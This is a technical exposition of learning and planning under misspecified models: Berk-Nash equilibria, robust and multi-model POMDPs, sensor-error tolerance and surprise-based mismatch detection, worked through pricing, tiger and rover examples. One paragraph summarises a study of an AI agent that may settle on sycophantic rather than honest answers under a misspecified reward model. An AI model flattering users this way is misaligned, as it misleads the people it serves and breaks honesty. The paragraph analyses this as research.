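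The score ignores any action that the agent never takes, so the belief about such an action can be badly wrong.

One of their examples is a seller who doesn't realise that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely. With numbers that fit the example, suppose a shop sells at most one item a day, at a price of 2 or 3, and has no costs. The chance of a sale is as follows.

| | Price 2 | Price 3 |
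|---|---|---|
| No sale yesterday | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sale yesterday | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The best long-run policy is to charge 2 after a day without a sale and 3 after a sale, which earns an average of 2.10 per day. In the owner's model, however, the chance of a sale depends only on the price. If the owner always charges 3, the shop makes a sale on 60% of days and earns an average of 1.80 per day. If the owner occasionally charges 2 instead, the shop makes a sale on 78% of those days and averages 1.56. The owner therefore has good evidence for charging 3 and keeps doing so. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and more days of the same kind will not change the owner's choice.

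Always charging 2 is another equilibrium. It earns 1.71 per day, and an owner who believes that price 3 would bring a sale on fewer than 57% of days has no reason to try price 3. If the owner did try it for a few days, the shop would make a sale on 73% of them, because earlier sales at the low price would have raised demand. The owner would switch to price 3 expecting to earn 2.19 per day, but would then earn only 1.80.

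Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the candidates meet some conditions. The main condition is that any candidate giving zero probability to a possible event has other candidates arbitrarily close to it that give every possible event positive probability. Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023), in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend this result to continuous states and actions under further conditions.

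*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that can answer honestly or flatter the user. Let p_H and p_S be the chances that an honest and a sycophantic answer earn a reward. If the agent's model is correctly specified, honesty is the only equilibrium whenever p_H exceeds p_S. With the paper's misspecified model, p_H must also be above 0.5 and p_S below it. If p_H is 0.8 and p_S is 0.6, honesty is rewarded more often, but the misspecified agent may not settle on it.

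### When learning converges and when it doesn't

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an impatient agent's policy and long-run visit frequencies both converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that the same holds in many problems where the agent considers only its immediate reward. For a patient agent, Esponda and Pouzo's proof also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more from any action.

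The extra condition matters because an equilibrium policy is optimal for a fixed belief, while a patient agent anticipates what it will learn. Suppose an agent can take a sure 2/3 now, or pay 1/3 to enter a second round, where it can take 2/3 or choose a gamble that looks worth 1.5 under its present belief. On entering, it will learn that the gamble is worthless. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that ignores this values the second round at 1.09 and enters. An agent that anticipates it values the round at 0.30 and takes the sure payment, so it settles on a choice that is not an equilibrium.

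None of these theorems guarantees that behaviour settles. In Esponda and Pouzo's static version of the pricing problem, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. Charging 2 therefore earns 68 on average, and charging 10 earns 20. The monopolist assumes that average sales equal a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, so every candidate model is false.

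While the monopolist charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. With these values, it expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so it raises the price. Using data from the high price alone, it then expects revenue of more than 53 from the low price and 20 from the high one, so it lowers the price again. Because neither price can last, the only equilibrium mixes the two. The monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36 and expects revenue of 66.7 from either price. Average revenue is also 66.7, so the overall forecast is correct, but always charging 2 would earn 1.3 more per period.

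There may be no equilibrium of any kind if a candidate rules out something that can happen. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples fits a choice between two machines. Machine A breaks down in a quarter of periods and machine B in three quarters. The agent considers only two models:

| | Chance that A breaks down | Chance that B breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
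| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a period without a breakdown is worth 1, and using B brings a bonus of 0.05. The agent then prefers A under model 1 and B under model 2. While it uses B, model 1 fits the data better, so it switches to A. A's first breakdown rules out model 1 permanently, and the agent returns to B. It stays there, earning 0.30 per period instead of the 0.75 it could earn with A, even though model 2 fits B's record badly. If model 1 allowed A a breakdown chance of up to 0.01, there would be an equilibrium in which the agent used A about 48% of the time and earned an average of 0.52 per period.

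### What a hidden state adds

When the agent can't see the state, two different models can give the same probability to every series of observations. In the simplest case, the models differ only in how they label the states. In the tiger problem, two successive reports about the same tiger agree 74.5% of the time whether their accuracy is 0.85 or 0.15. An agent that never sees its rewards or the tiger cannot tell these models apart, however long it listens. But if the true accuracy is 0.85 and the agent settles on 0.15, it opens the tiger's door 97% of the time and receives an average of −96.7 for opening.

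Xiong and colleagues can therefore identify a POMDP only up to the labels of its hidden states. The labels matter to their agent because it knows the reward for each state but doesn't observe the rewards it receives. They suggest using outside knowledge to assign the labels. In finance, for example, economic indicators can show which of two hidden states is the rising market. Russo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a known sensor.

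An agent can also mistake a hidden variable for noise. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who looks for jobs in an economy with good and bad times. Suppose the two are equally likely in every period. In good times, an employed worker loses her job with probability 0.02 and an unemployed worker receives an offer with probability 0.8. In bad times, these probabilities are 0.18 and 0.2. An offer is available in 50% of periods on average, but only 26% of the time just after a dismissal, because most dismissals happen in bad times.

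The worker treats offers as independent events with one fixed probability. She finds out whether an offer is available only when she is out of work, so dismissals are overrepresented in her data, a problem related to confounding in logged data. If wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and her discount factor is 0.95, she settles on an estimate of 44% and accepts any wage above 0.43, while the best threshold is 0.46. Because she accepts more jobs, a larger share of her searches begin with a dismissal, which keeps her estimate low. The error reduces her expected earnings by only about 0.1% here, because slightly lower thresholds are almost as good as the best one.

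Which false model the agent learns also depends on what it can observe. The earlier tiger has two equally common moods. Every report is right in one, and 70% are right in the other. An agent that ignores the mood and can check every report settles on an accuracy of 85%. If it sees only whether the first two reports in each round agree, which they do 79% of the time, it settles on 88%, or on 12% with the labels reversed.

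### Exploration and richer models

Forced exploration corrects beliefs about actions that the agent would otherwise never try. Esponda and Pouzo study equilibria that remain when the agent takes every action with at least a small probability. In the shop, this rules out always charging 2. The owner switches to always charging 3, which raises average earnings from 1.71 to 1.80, before counting the cost of the trials. Earnings don't reach 2.10 because trying both prices doesn't add yesterday's sale to the owner's model.

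Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. Xiong and colleagues allowed 5,000 trials of each action in every episode of their experiment. In the tiger problem, the agent would have to open 10,000 doors per episode without listening first, losing an average of 45 points each time.

Expanding the set of candidates can solve the problem by including the true model. If the owner estimates a separate chance of a sale for each price and each outcome of the previous day, the true model becomes one of the candidates, and with enough trials the owner can learn to earn 2.10. Adding an accuracy of 75% to the sensor example has the same effect. But the new candidates have to include whatever the original ones left out. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) proposes an agent that discards implausible candidates and adds finer ones around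 the promising ones. In its simulations, learning converged to the closest model in the family. If the whole family leaves out yesterday's sale, adding finer candidates from that family doesn't correct the omission.

Larger sets of candidate models are also harder to learn from. Esponda and Pouzo note that with infinitely many parameters, Bayesian updating can fail to find the true model even when it is among the candidates. When the state is hidden, adding the missing variable to the model can remove the guarantee of learning. For example, a tiger with two positions and two moods has four hidden states, but there are only two possible reports. Xiong and colleagues require the states' observation probabilities to be linearly independent, which is impossible with four states and two reports. Russo and colleagues require at least as many possible observations as states.

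### Tests of fit and slower updating

The odds compare the candidates only with each other, so a candidate can be favored 70 to 1 and still fit the data badly. A test of fit compares each candidate with the data directly. If the sensor's accuracy were 60%, about 60 of 100 reports would be correct, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The actual 75 is three standard deviations too many. If the accuracy were 90%, about 90 would be correct, with a standard deviation of 3, so 75 is five standard deviations too few. The agent can therefore reject both candidates, even though updating has made it almost certain of one.

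The test can reveal an error only if it checks a feature of the data that the model predicts wrongly. A shop owner who always charges 3 and checks the overall share of days with a sale finds the 60% that the model predicts. The error appears only if the owner separates the days by what happened the day before, which gives 30% and 80%. For the tiger with two moods, the share of correct reports is also as predicted, but successive reports agree 79% of the time instead of the predicted 74.5%. This difference takes about 850 rounds to reach three standard errors. No test can distinguish models that predict the same observations, such as the relabelled tiger models. A failed test also doesn't show which variable is missing.

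Tempered updating raises each likelihood to a power below 1, so each observation counts for less and the agent becomes less certain. With a power of 1/2, the odds in favour of 60% after 100 typical reports are about 8 to 1 instead of 70 to 1. After 1,000 reports they are still over a billion to one, so a fixed power only delays the false certainty.

To stay unsure, the agent has to lower the power as its data grow. If it always gives its whole record the weight of ten reports, the odds stay near 1.5 to 1. Averaging the two candidates by these odds gives a predicted accuracy of 72%, which is closer to the true 75% than either candidate is. But the same rule also keeps an agent unsure when one of its candidates is true. If the candidates were 60% and the true 75%, the odds in favour of 75% would stay at about 1.6 to 1, however many reports the agent checked.

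## Planning and testing for a model that may be wrong

An agent that has rejected all its candidate models still has to act, and a designer often has to settle on a policy before there are any data to test. Robust planning replaces the agent's single model with a set of models that might be true, and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies π of [ min over models M in the set of V(π; M) ].

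Suppose listening in the tiger problem is accurate with probability either 0.70 or 0.85, and the designer doesn't know which. The table gives the discounted reward for three policies that each wait for a fixed lead.

| Opens a door at a lead of | Accuracy 0.70 | Accuracy 0.85 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −45.7 | 19.4 | −45.7 | −13.2 |
| 3 | −12.7 | 16.3 | −12.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −7.7 | 8.6 | −7.7 | 0.5 |

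The robust choice is a lead of four, which is also what an agent would choose if it assumed an accuracy of 0.70. *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Saghafian, 2015) gives a general condition under which robust planning reduces to planning with a single model. One model is less informative than another if its observations could be produced by randomly scrambling the other's. For example, reversing a random 21% of reports with an accuracy of 0.85 lowers their accuracy to 0.70. If one model in the set is less informative than all the others, it is the worst case whatever the agent believes, and robust planning is no harder than planning with that model. Many sets have no such model. When experts disagree about which action works, each expert's model may be the worst case for a different policy.

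### A fixed model or a changing one

The formula above assumes that one model in the set is true and stays true. Some robust planners instead guard against an imaginary adversary who knows everything the agent has done and observed, and who may pick a different model at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls this difference "stickiness". It compares full stickiness (the model stays fixed), zero stickiness (the model may change at every step) and an intermediate rule tied to the agent's observations. In its example, the best policy and its value depend on which of the three applies.

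The difference matters because a changing adversary can exploit the way the agent's actions depend on its history. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rover that can cross a sandy corridor or go around it. The rover can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in sand with large, angular grains or small, smooth ones. It measures grain size and then texture, each with 99% accuracy. Crossing is worth 1, going around 0.9 and getting stuck 0. If all four kinds of sand are equally likely, the policy of crossing only when the measurements indicate passable sand has an expected value of 0.940.

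Suppose every observation probability may be wrong by up to 0.10, and the grains are large and angular, so the rover should go around. If it measures the size correctly, it gets stuck only if it then misreads the texture. If it misreads the size, it drives into the sand when it reads the texture correctly and goes around when it misreads that too. A fixed sensor that misreads angular grains 11% of the time therefore hurts the rover after a correct size reading but helps it after a wrong one. An adversary that can change the sensor's error rate between those cases can make the texture sensor unreliable after a correct size reading and 99% accurate after a wrong one. The policy's worst-case value is 0.852 with a fixed sensor and 0.847 with a changing one. The gap is small because the rover seldom misreads the size.

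The agent also cannot learn how accurate listening is if an adversary chooses the accuracy again before every report, because past reports are then no evidence about the accuracy of the next one. If the accuracy is fixed at 0.70 or 0.85, the agent can work out which it is from how often successive reports agree. Guarding against an adversary that changes the accuracy is too cautious if the true model never changes, but it makes sense for a sensor whose errors vary with circumstances that the model leaves out.

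Considering the changing adversary is useful in practice even when the model is fixed. This adversary can do everything a fixed one can, so a policy's worst value against it is a lower bound on the policy's worst value against a fixed one. Kraske and colleagues show that computing this bound takes polynomial time for a policy with finite memory. No polynomial-time method can compute the worst value against a fixed adversary unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

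### Several experts, one policy

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study problems in which the true model is one of a finite list and does not change. In their example, managers protecting an endangered bird can either control feral cats or do nothing. The bird population is small, medium or large, but observers can only report it as small or large. One expert thinks that controlling cats leaves a small population small 60% of the time, and a second puts this at 20%. A third agrees with the first about the cats, but thinks observers are more likely to report a medium population as large. Bovy and colleagues look for a policy that does well whichever expert is right, without assigning probabilities to the experts.

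They solve this by making the correct expert part of the hidden state. A state is then a pair (s, i), where the population s changes according to expert i's rules and i never changes. Choosing the worst expert now means choosing the worst initial belief about i. For any one initial belief, the problem is an ordinary POMDP, and the value of its best policy is

V*(b) = max over π of Σᵢ b(i) V(π; Mᵢ).

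Each policy contributes a straight line or plane to V*, so V* is convex, and linear programming can find the belief at which it is lowest.

Suppose that controlling the cats is worth 0 if the first expert is right and 8 if the second is, while doing nothing is worth 6 if the first is right and 2 if the second is. Doing nothing guarantees 2, and controlling the cats guarantees only 0. But a manager who controls the cats with probability 1/2 gets an average of at least 3. Lowering that probability to 1/3 raises the guaranteed average to 4, the point at which both experts predict the same average result.

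That point is a probability of 1/3, which guarantees an average of 4 whichever expert is right. No policy can guarantee more, because both actions are worth 4 if the two experts are equally likely to be right. The policy with the best worst case may therefore have to choose its actions at random. No policy has a higher average than this one under the least favourable weights on the experts.

For longer problems, Bovy and colleagues adapt an existing POMDP algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best value at every belief:

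1. Use the lower bound to find the initial belief with the lowest value.
2. Search forward from that belief and tighten both bounds along the way.
3. Repeat until the bounds at the current worst belief are close enough.

A second linear program then gives the probabilities with which the agent should mix the policies it has found.

No benchmarks existed, so they built two and allowed an hour for each problem. The first consisted of random versions of the bird problem. With three population levels, three actions and three experts, the algorithm took 34 minutes when the experts disagreed about both transitions and observations, about a minute when they disagreed only about transitions, and a minute and a half when they disagreed only about observations. Of seven versions of different sizes, it finished one when the experts disagreed about both, two when they disagreed only about transitions,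 and five when they disagreed only about observations. This suggests that disagreement about observations is easier to handle.

The second benchmark is RockSample, where the models differ in which rocks are valuable. On a 3 by 3 grid with one good rock, the algorithm took 42 seconds for two rocks, 13 minutes for three and 47 minutes for four, and did not finish for five. Solving the four models of the four-rock problem separately took 44 seconds in total. Computing time is the main obstacle to using the method on larger problems.

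### What caution costs

A common objection to robust policies is that they give up too much reward when the designer's preferred model is correct. The table of RockSample results allows a direct check by comparing a rover that knows which model is true, one that follows the robust policy, and one that plans with a wrong model from the list.

| Grid and rocks | Knows the true model | Robust policy earns at least | Plans with a wrong model |
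|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, one good rock of two | 16.31 to 17.65 | 15.55 | −1.35 to −0.84 |
| 3 by 3, one good rock of four | 17.17 to 18.07 | 14.37 | −1.35 to −0.45 |
| 3 by 3, two good rocks of three | 23.75 to 26.22 | 22.56 | 5.70 to 9.07 |
| 5 by 5, one good rock of two | 14.78 to 15.13 | 13.51 | −1.51 to −1.16 |

In all seven problems that Bovy and colleagues compared in this way, planning robustly lowered the reward by at most 5% to 20% relative to what a fully informed rover would earn, while planning with a wrong model usually lowered it by more than 100%.

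RockSample favours cautious planning because the rover can check a rock from a distance. With a robust policy, the rover can find out which model is true and then act almost as well as if it had known from the start. The rover with a wrong model is certain which rocks are good, so it has no reason to check.

In the tiger problem, the robust policy loses 10.7 if the accuracy is 0.85, more than half of the available 19.4, but it avoids a loss of 38.0 if the accuracy is 0.70. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help a robust planner. Any departure from a lead of four reports lowers its reward at an accuracy of 0.70, and doing better with a good sensor doesn't raise its worst-case reward. The agent therefore keeps waiting for a lead of four even after thousands of reports that indicate an accuracy of 0.85. Whether this caution is justified depends largely on whether the designer had good reason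 to include 0.70 in the set of possible accuracies.

### Averaging, and weighing the best case against the worst

Li and Denton, in *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, instead maximise reward averaged over the models. The designer gives each model an initial weight, and the agent updates the weights from its observations. This again makes the model part of the hidden state. The robust method for disagreeing experts differs only in using the least favourable initial weights.

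One application is monitoring men with low-risk prostate cancer, where doctors must decide when to take a biopsy. Four large studies produced significantly different estimates of how fast the cancer progresses and how often a biopsy misses it. A new patient may resemble the men in any of the four studies, and his test results gradually change the weight given to each study's estimates.

With equal weights on the two accuracies in the tiger problem, the best fixed lead is three, which earns an average of 1.8. An averaging planner also has a reason to learn, because it gains from switching to a lead of two once it is confident in its hearing. But a good average can include a very bad result under one model, and the designer has to justify the weights. Li and Denton point out that even if every model is false, the agent will favour the one that best explains its observations. As the previous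 section showed, that model doesn't always lead to the least harmful policy.

Saghafian proposes a compromise for an agent that can't assign weights to the models. The agent scores an action by

α · (value under the worst model) + (1 − α) · (value under the best model),

where α is its pessimism, from 0 to 1. Applied to the whole policies in the table for the tiger problem, this rule selects a lead of two for α below 0.09, three for α up to 0.61, and four above that. Saghafian applies the rule at every step, so the best and worst models can change during a run. This has a computational drawback, because the value function may no longer be convex, and standard POMDP algorithms rely on convexity. It stays convex if the worst model is the same for every belief, as it is when one model is the least informative.

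In a test with three states, three actions and three models, Saghafian computed the average loss over 231 initial beliefs, treating each model as equally likely to be true. A pessimism of 0.7 gave the smallest loss, and values between 0.6 and 0.9 did better than either extreme. This result supports the view that pure worst-case planning is too cautious, but the test measured average loss, which a worst-case planner doesn't try to minimise. A planner that optimised the average directly would be a more demanding comparison. Saghafian also proves an upper bound on the loss, but it grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so it is even looser for long horizons than the bounds discussed earlier.

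### How wrong may the sensor model be?

All these methods need a set of models, and a designer may not know how large to make it. Kraske and colleagues instead start with a finished policy and ask how far the observation model can be from the truth before the policy loses more than a given share of its value. This is useful for systems such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose policy comes from QMDP and an approximate sensor model.

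Let δ be the largest error in any observation probability. The method finds the largest tolerable δ by bisection:

1. Start with a lower end of 0 and an upper end of 1.
2. Take the midpoint as δ, and compute the policy's lowest value over all observation models within δ of the original.
3. If the loss is acceptable, make the midpoint the new lower end. Otherwise make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat until the two ends are less than 10⁻⁷ apart, which takes 24 rounds.

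Bisection works because a larger δ only adds models to the set, so the lowest value never rises. The method doesn't add observations that have zero probability under the original model.

Considering every possible history would make the second step infeasible, so Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory values and a rule for moving between them. In the tiger problem, the memory is the current lead. They prove that a changing adversary gains nothing by using the history beyond the controller's current memory value.

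The table shows the tolerable δ for the best policies in three standard problems. In the third, a carer has to judge whether a baby is hungry from whether it cries.

| Acceptable loss | Tiger | RockSample, 5 by 5 | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.015 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 45% | 0.026 | any | 0.26 |
| 85% | 0.047 | any | 0.50 |

In RockSample, no error in the sensor reduces the rover's reward by more than about 35%, probably because the rover earns much of its reward by leaving the grid, which doesn't require the sensor. The tiger policy is far more sensitive to sensor error, because a slightly less accurate sensor leads to more encounters with the tiger, each with a penalty of 100 points. For the tiger problem, guarding against a fixed sensor error gave figures within 0.0001 of those for a changing one.

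These figures measure the total loss of value, which includes both the planning loss and the loss caused by a poorer sensor. When the accuracy of listening falls from 0.85 to 0.835, the policy's value falls by a quarter, from 19.4 to 14.5. But requiring a lead of two is still the best policy at that accuracy, so the planning loss is zero and a correct model wouldn't help. At an accuracy of 0.803, the policy's value is 2.9, while the best policy's would be 9.5. Of the total fall of 16.5 points, 9.9 are due to the poorer sensor and 6.6 to the outdated policy. A low tolerance may therefore be a reason to buy a better sensor rather than to look for a better policy.

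The method is fast enough for fairly large problems. It took 31 minutes on an 8 by 8 RockSample problem with 16,385 states and a changing adversary. The version for a fixed adversary ran out of memory on a tiger problem with a horizon of six steps, which the version for a changing adversary solved in about a hundredth of a second.

### Two policies with the same error rate

Robustness can also be a reason to choose between policies that perform equally well under the assumed model. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting machine parts, half of which are faulty. One policy is designed for an inspection machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with about 90% accuracy. If the stated accuracies are right, both policies let through about one in a hundred faulty parts.

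The policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error. This advantage disappeared only when the acceptable share of mistakes approached one half. At that point both policies tolerated any error, because only half the parts are faulty.

Repeated measurement can produce such a difference. Suppose the first policy accepts a part after one pass, and the second only after two passes in a row. The chance of accepting a faulty part is 0.010 for the first policy and, because the second machine is 90.23% accurate, 0.0977² = 0.0095 for the second. If both machines err 5 percentage points more often, these chances rise to 0.060 and 0.022. This calculation assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent. If a badly calibrated machine makes the same mistake every time it measures the same part, a second measurement offers no protection, and the problem would not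 show up in either policy's tolerance figure.

### Noticing a mismatch while acting

An agent can also look for signs of a wrong model while it acts, by comparing Z, the probability that its model gave to each observation, with the values that the model predicts. One way to do this is to keep a running total:

1. Before each observation, compute the expected surprise, −Σ Z(o) ln Z(o), summed over the possible observations o.
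2. After the observation, compute the actual surprise, −ln Z(o).
3. Add the difference between the two to a running total.

If the model is correct, the total fluctuates around zero. A steady rise or fall is a sign of mismatch. The total rises if the observations are less predictable than the model implies, and falls if they are more predictable.

Suppose a noisy fan lowers the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.70 without the agent knowing. Each possible first report in a round has probability 1/2 at either accuracy, so the first report can't reveal the change. The agent expects the second report to agree with the first 74.5% of the time, but they agree only 58% of the time. Average surprise at the second report rises from 0.57 to 0.74, and the excess reaches three standard deviations after about 63 rounds. The agent can react sooner if it also counts how often it meets the tiger. It expects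 this in 3.0% of rounds, but it happens in 15.5%, and the difference reaches three standard deviations after about 17 rounds. The agent loses an average of 10.5 points per round, or about 180 points over those 17 rounds.

Smaller errors take much longer to detect. A fall in accuracy to 0.835 reduces the policy's value by a quarter, but detecting it by comparing the first two reports would take about 4,100 rounds. Monitoring is therefore best suited to large errors, and a designer has to allow for small ones in advance.

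Like the earlier tests of fit, this one can't detect swapped labels for the two doors or an error about an action the agent never takes. It also can't detect an error in the reward function unless the agent observes its rewards.

The test also doesn't identify the cause. The first two reports would also agree 58% of the time if the accuracy were still 0.85 but the tiger now switched doors with probability 0.34 between reports. A less accurate sensor calls for more reports, while a moving tiger makes old reports less relevant. To distinguish the two, the agent could listen a third time whether or not the first two reports agree. The third report would agree with the first 58% of the time if the sensor had become worse, and 53% of the time if the tiger were moving.

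### Planning after the environment has changed

In *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) propose a way for an agent to work out what has changed while it keeps planning. Their example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction, visibility or mechanical stress. They split the state into variables, each with its own rule for how it changes, and represent a shift σ as a change to one or more of these rules. The sensor readings are among the variables, so a shift can affect them too.

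The agent keeps a joint belief over the state and the shift. After action a and observation o, it updates the belief to

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) · Σₛ T_σ(s, a, s′) b(s, σ) / Pr(o | a, b),

where T_σ is the transition rule under shift σ. This is the ordinary filter with the shift added to the hidden state, just as the earlier methods added the correct expert. For any finite planning horizon, Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function remains convex and made up of linear pieces. Standard POMDP methods therefore still apply, and the planner can value an action for what it would reveal about the shift.

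They also show that observations may not be enough to identify a shift. Suppose a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. Something could be turning half of the tails into heads, or it could be turning every tail into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions if the underlying coin changes. If the coin would otherwise land heads 90% of the time, the first explanation gives 95% heads and the second gives 55%.

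Ceriscioli and Mohan present no experiments, and their update assumes that the shift has already happened and stays the same. The true shift must also be among the possibilities the agent considers. Otherwise, the joint belief may settle on the closest of them, and the agent needs a separate check, such as the running total of surprise, to detect that none fits.
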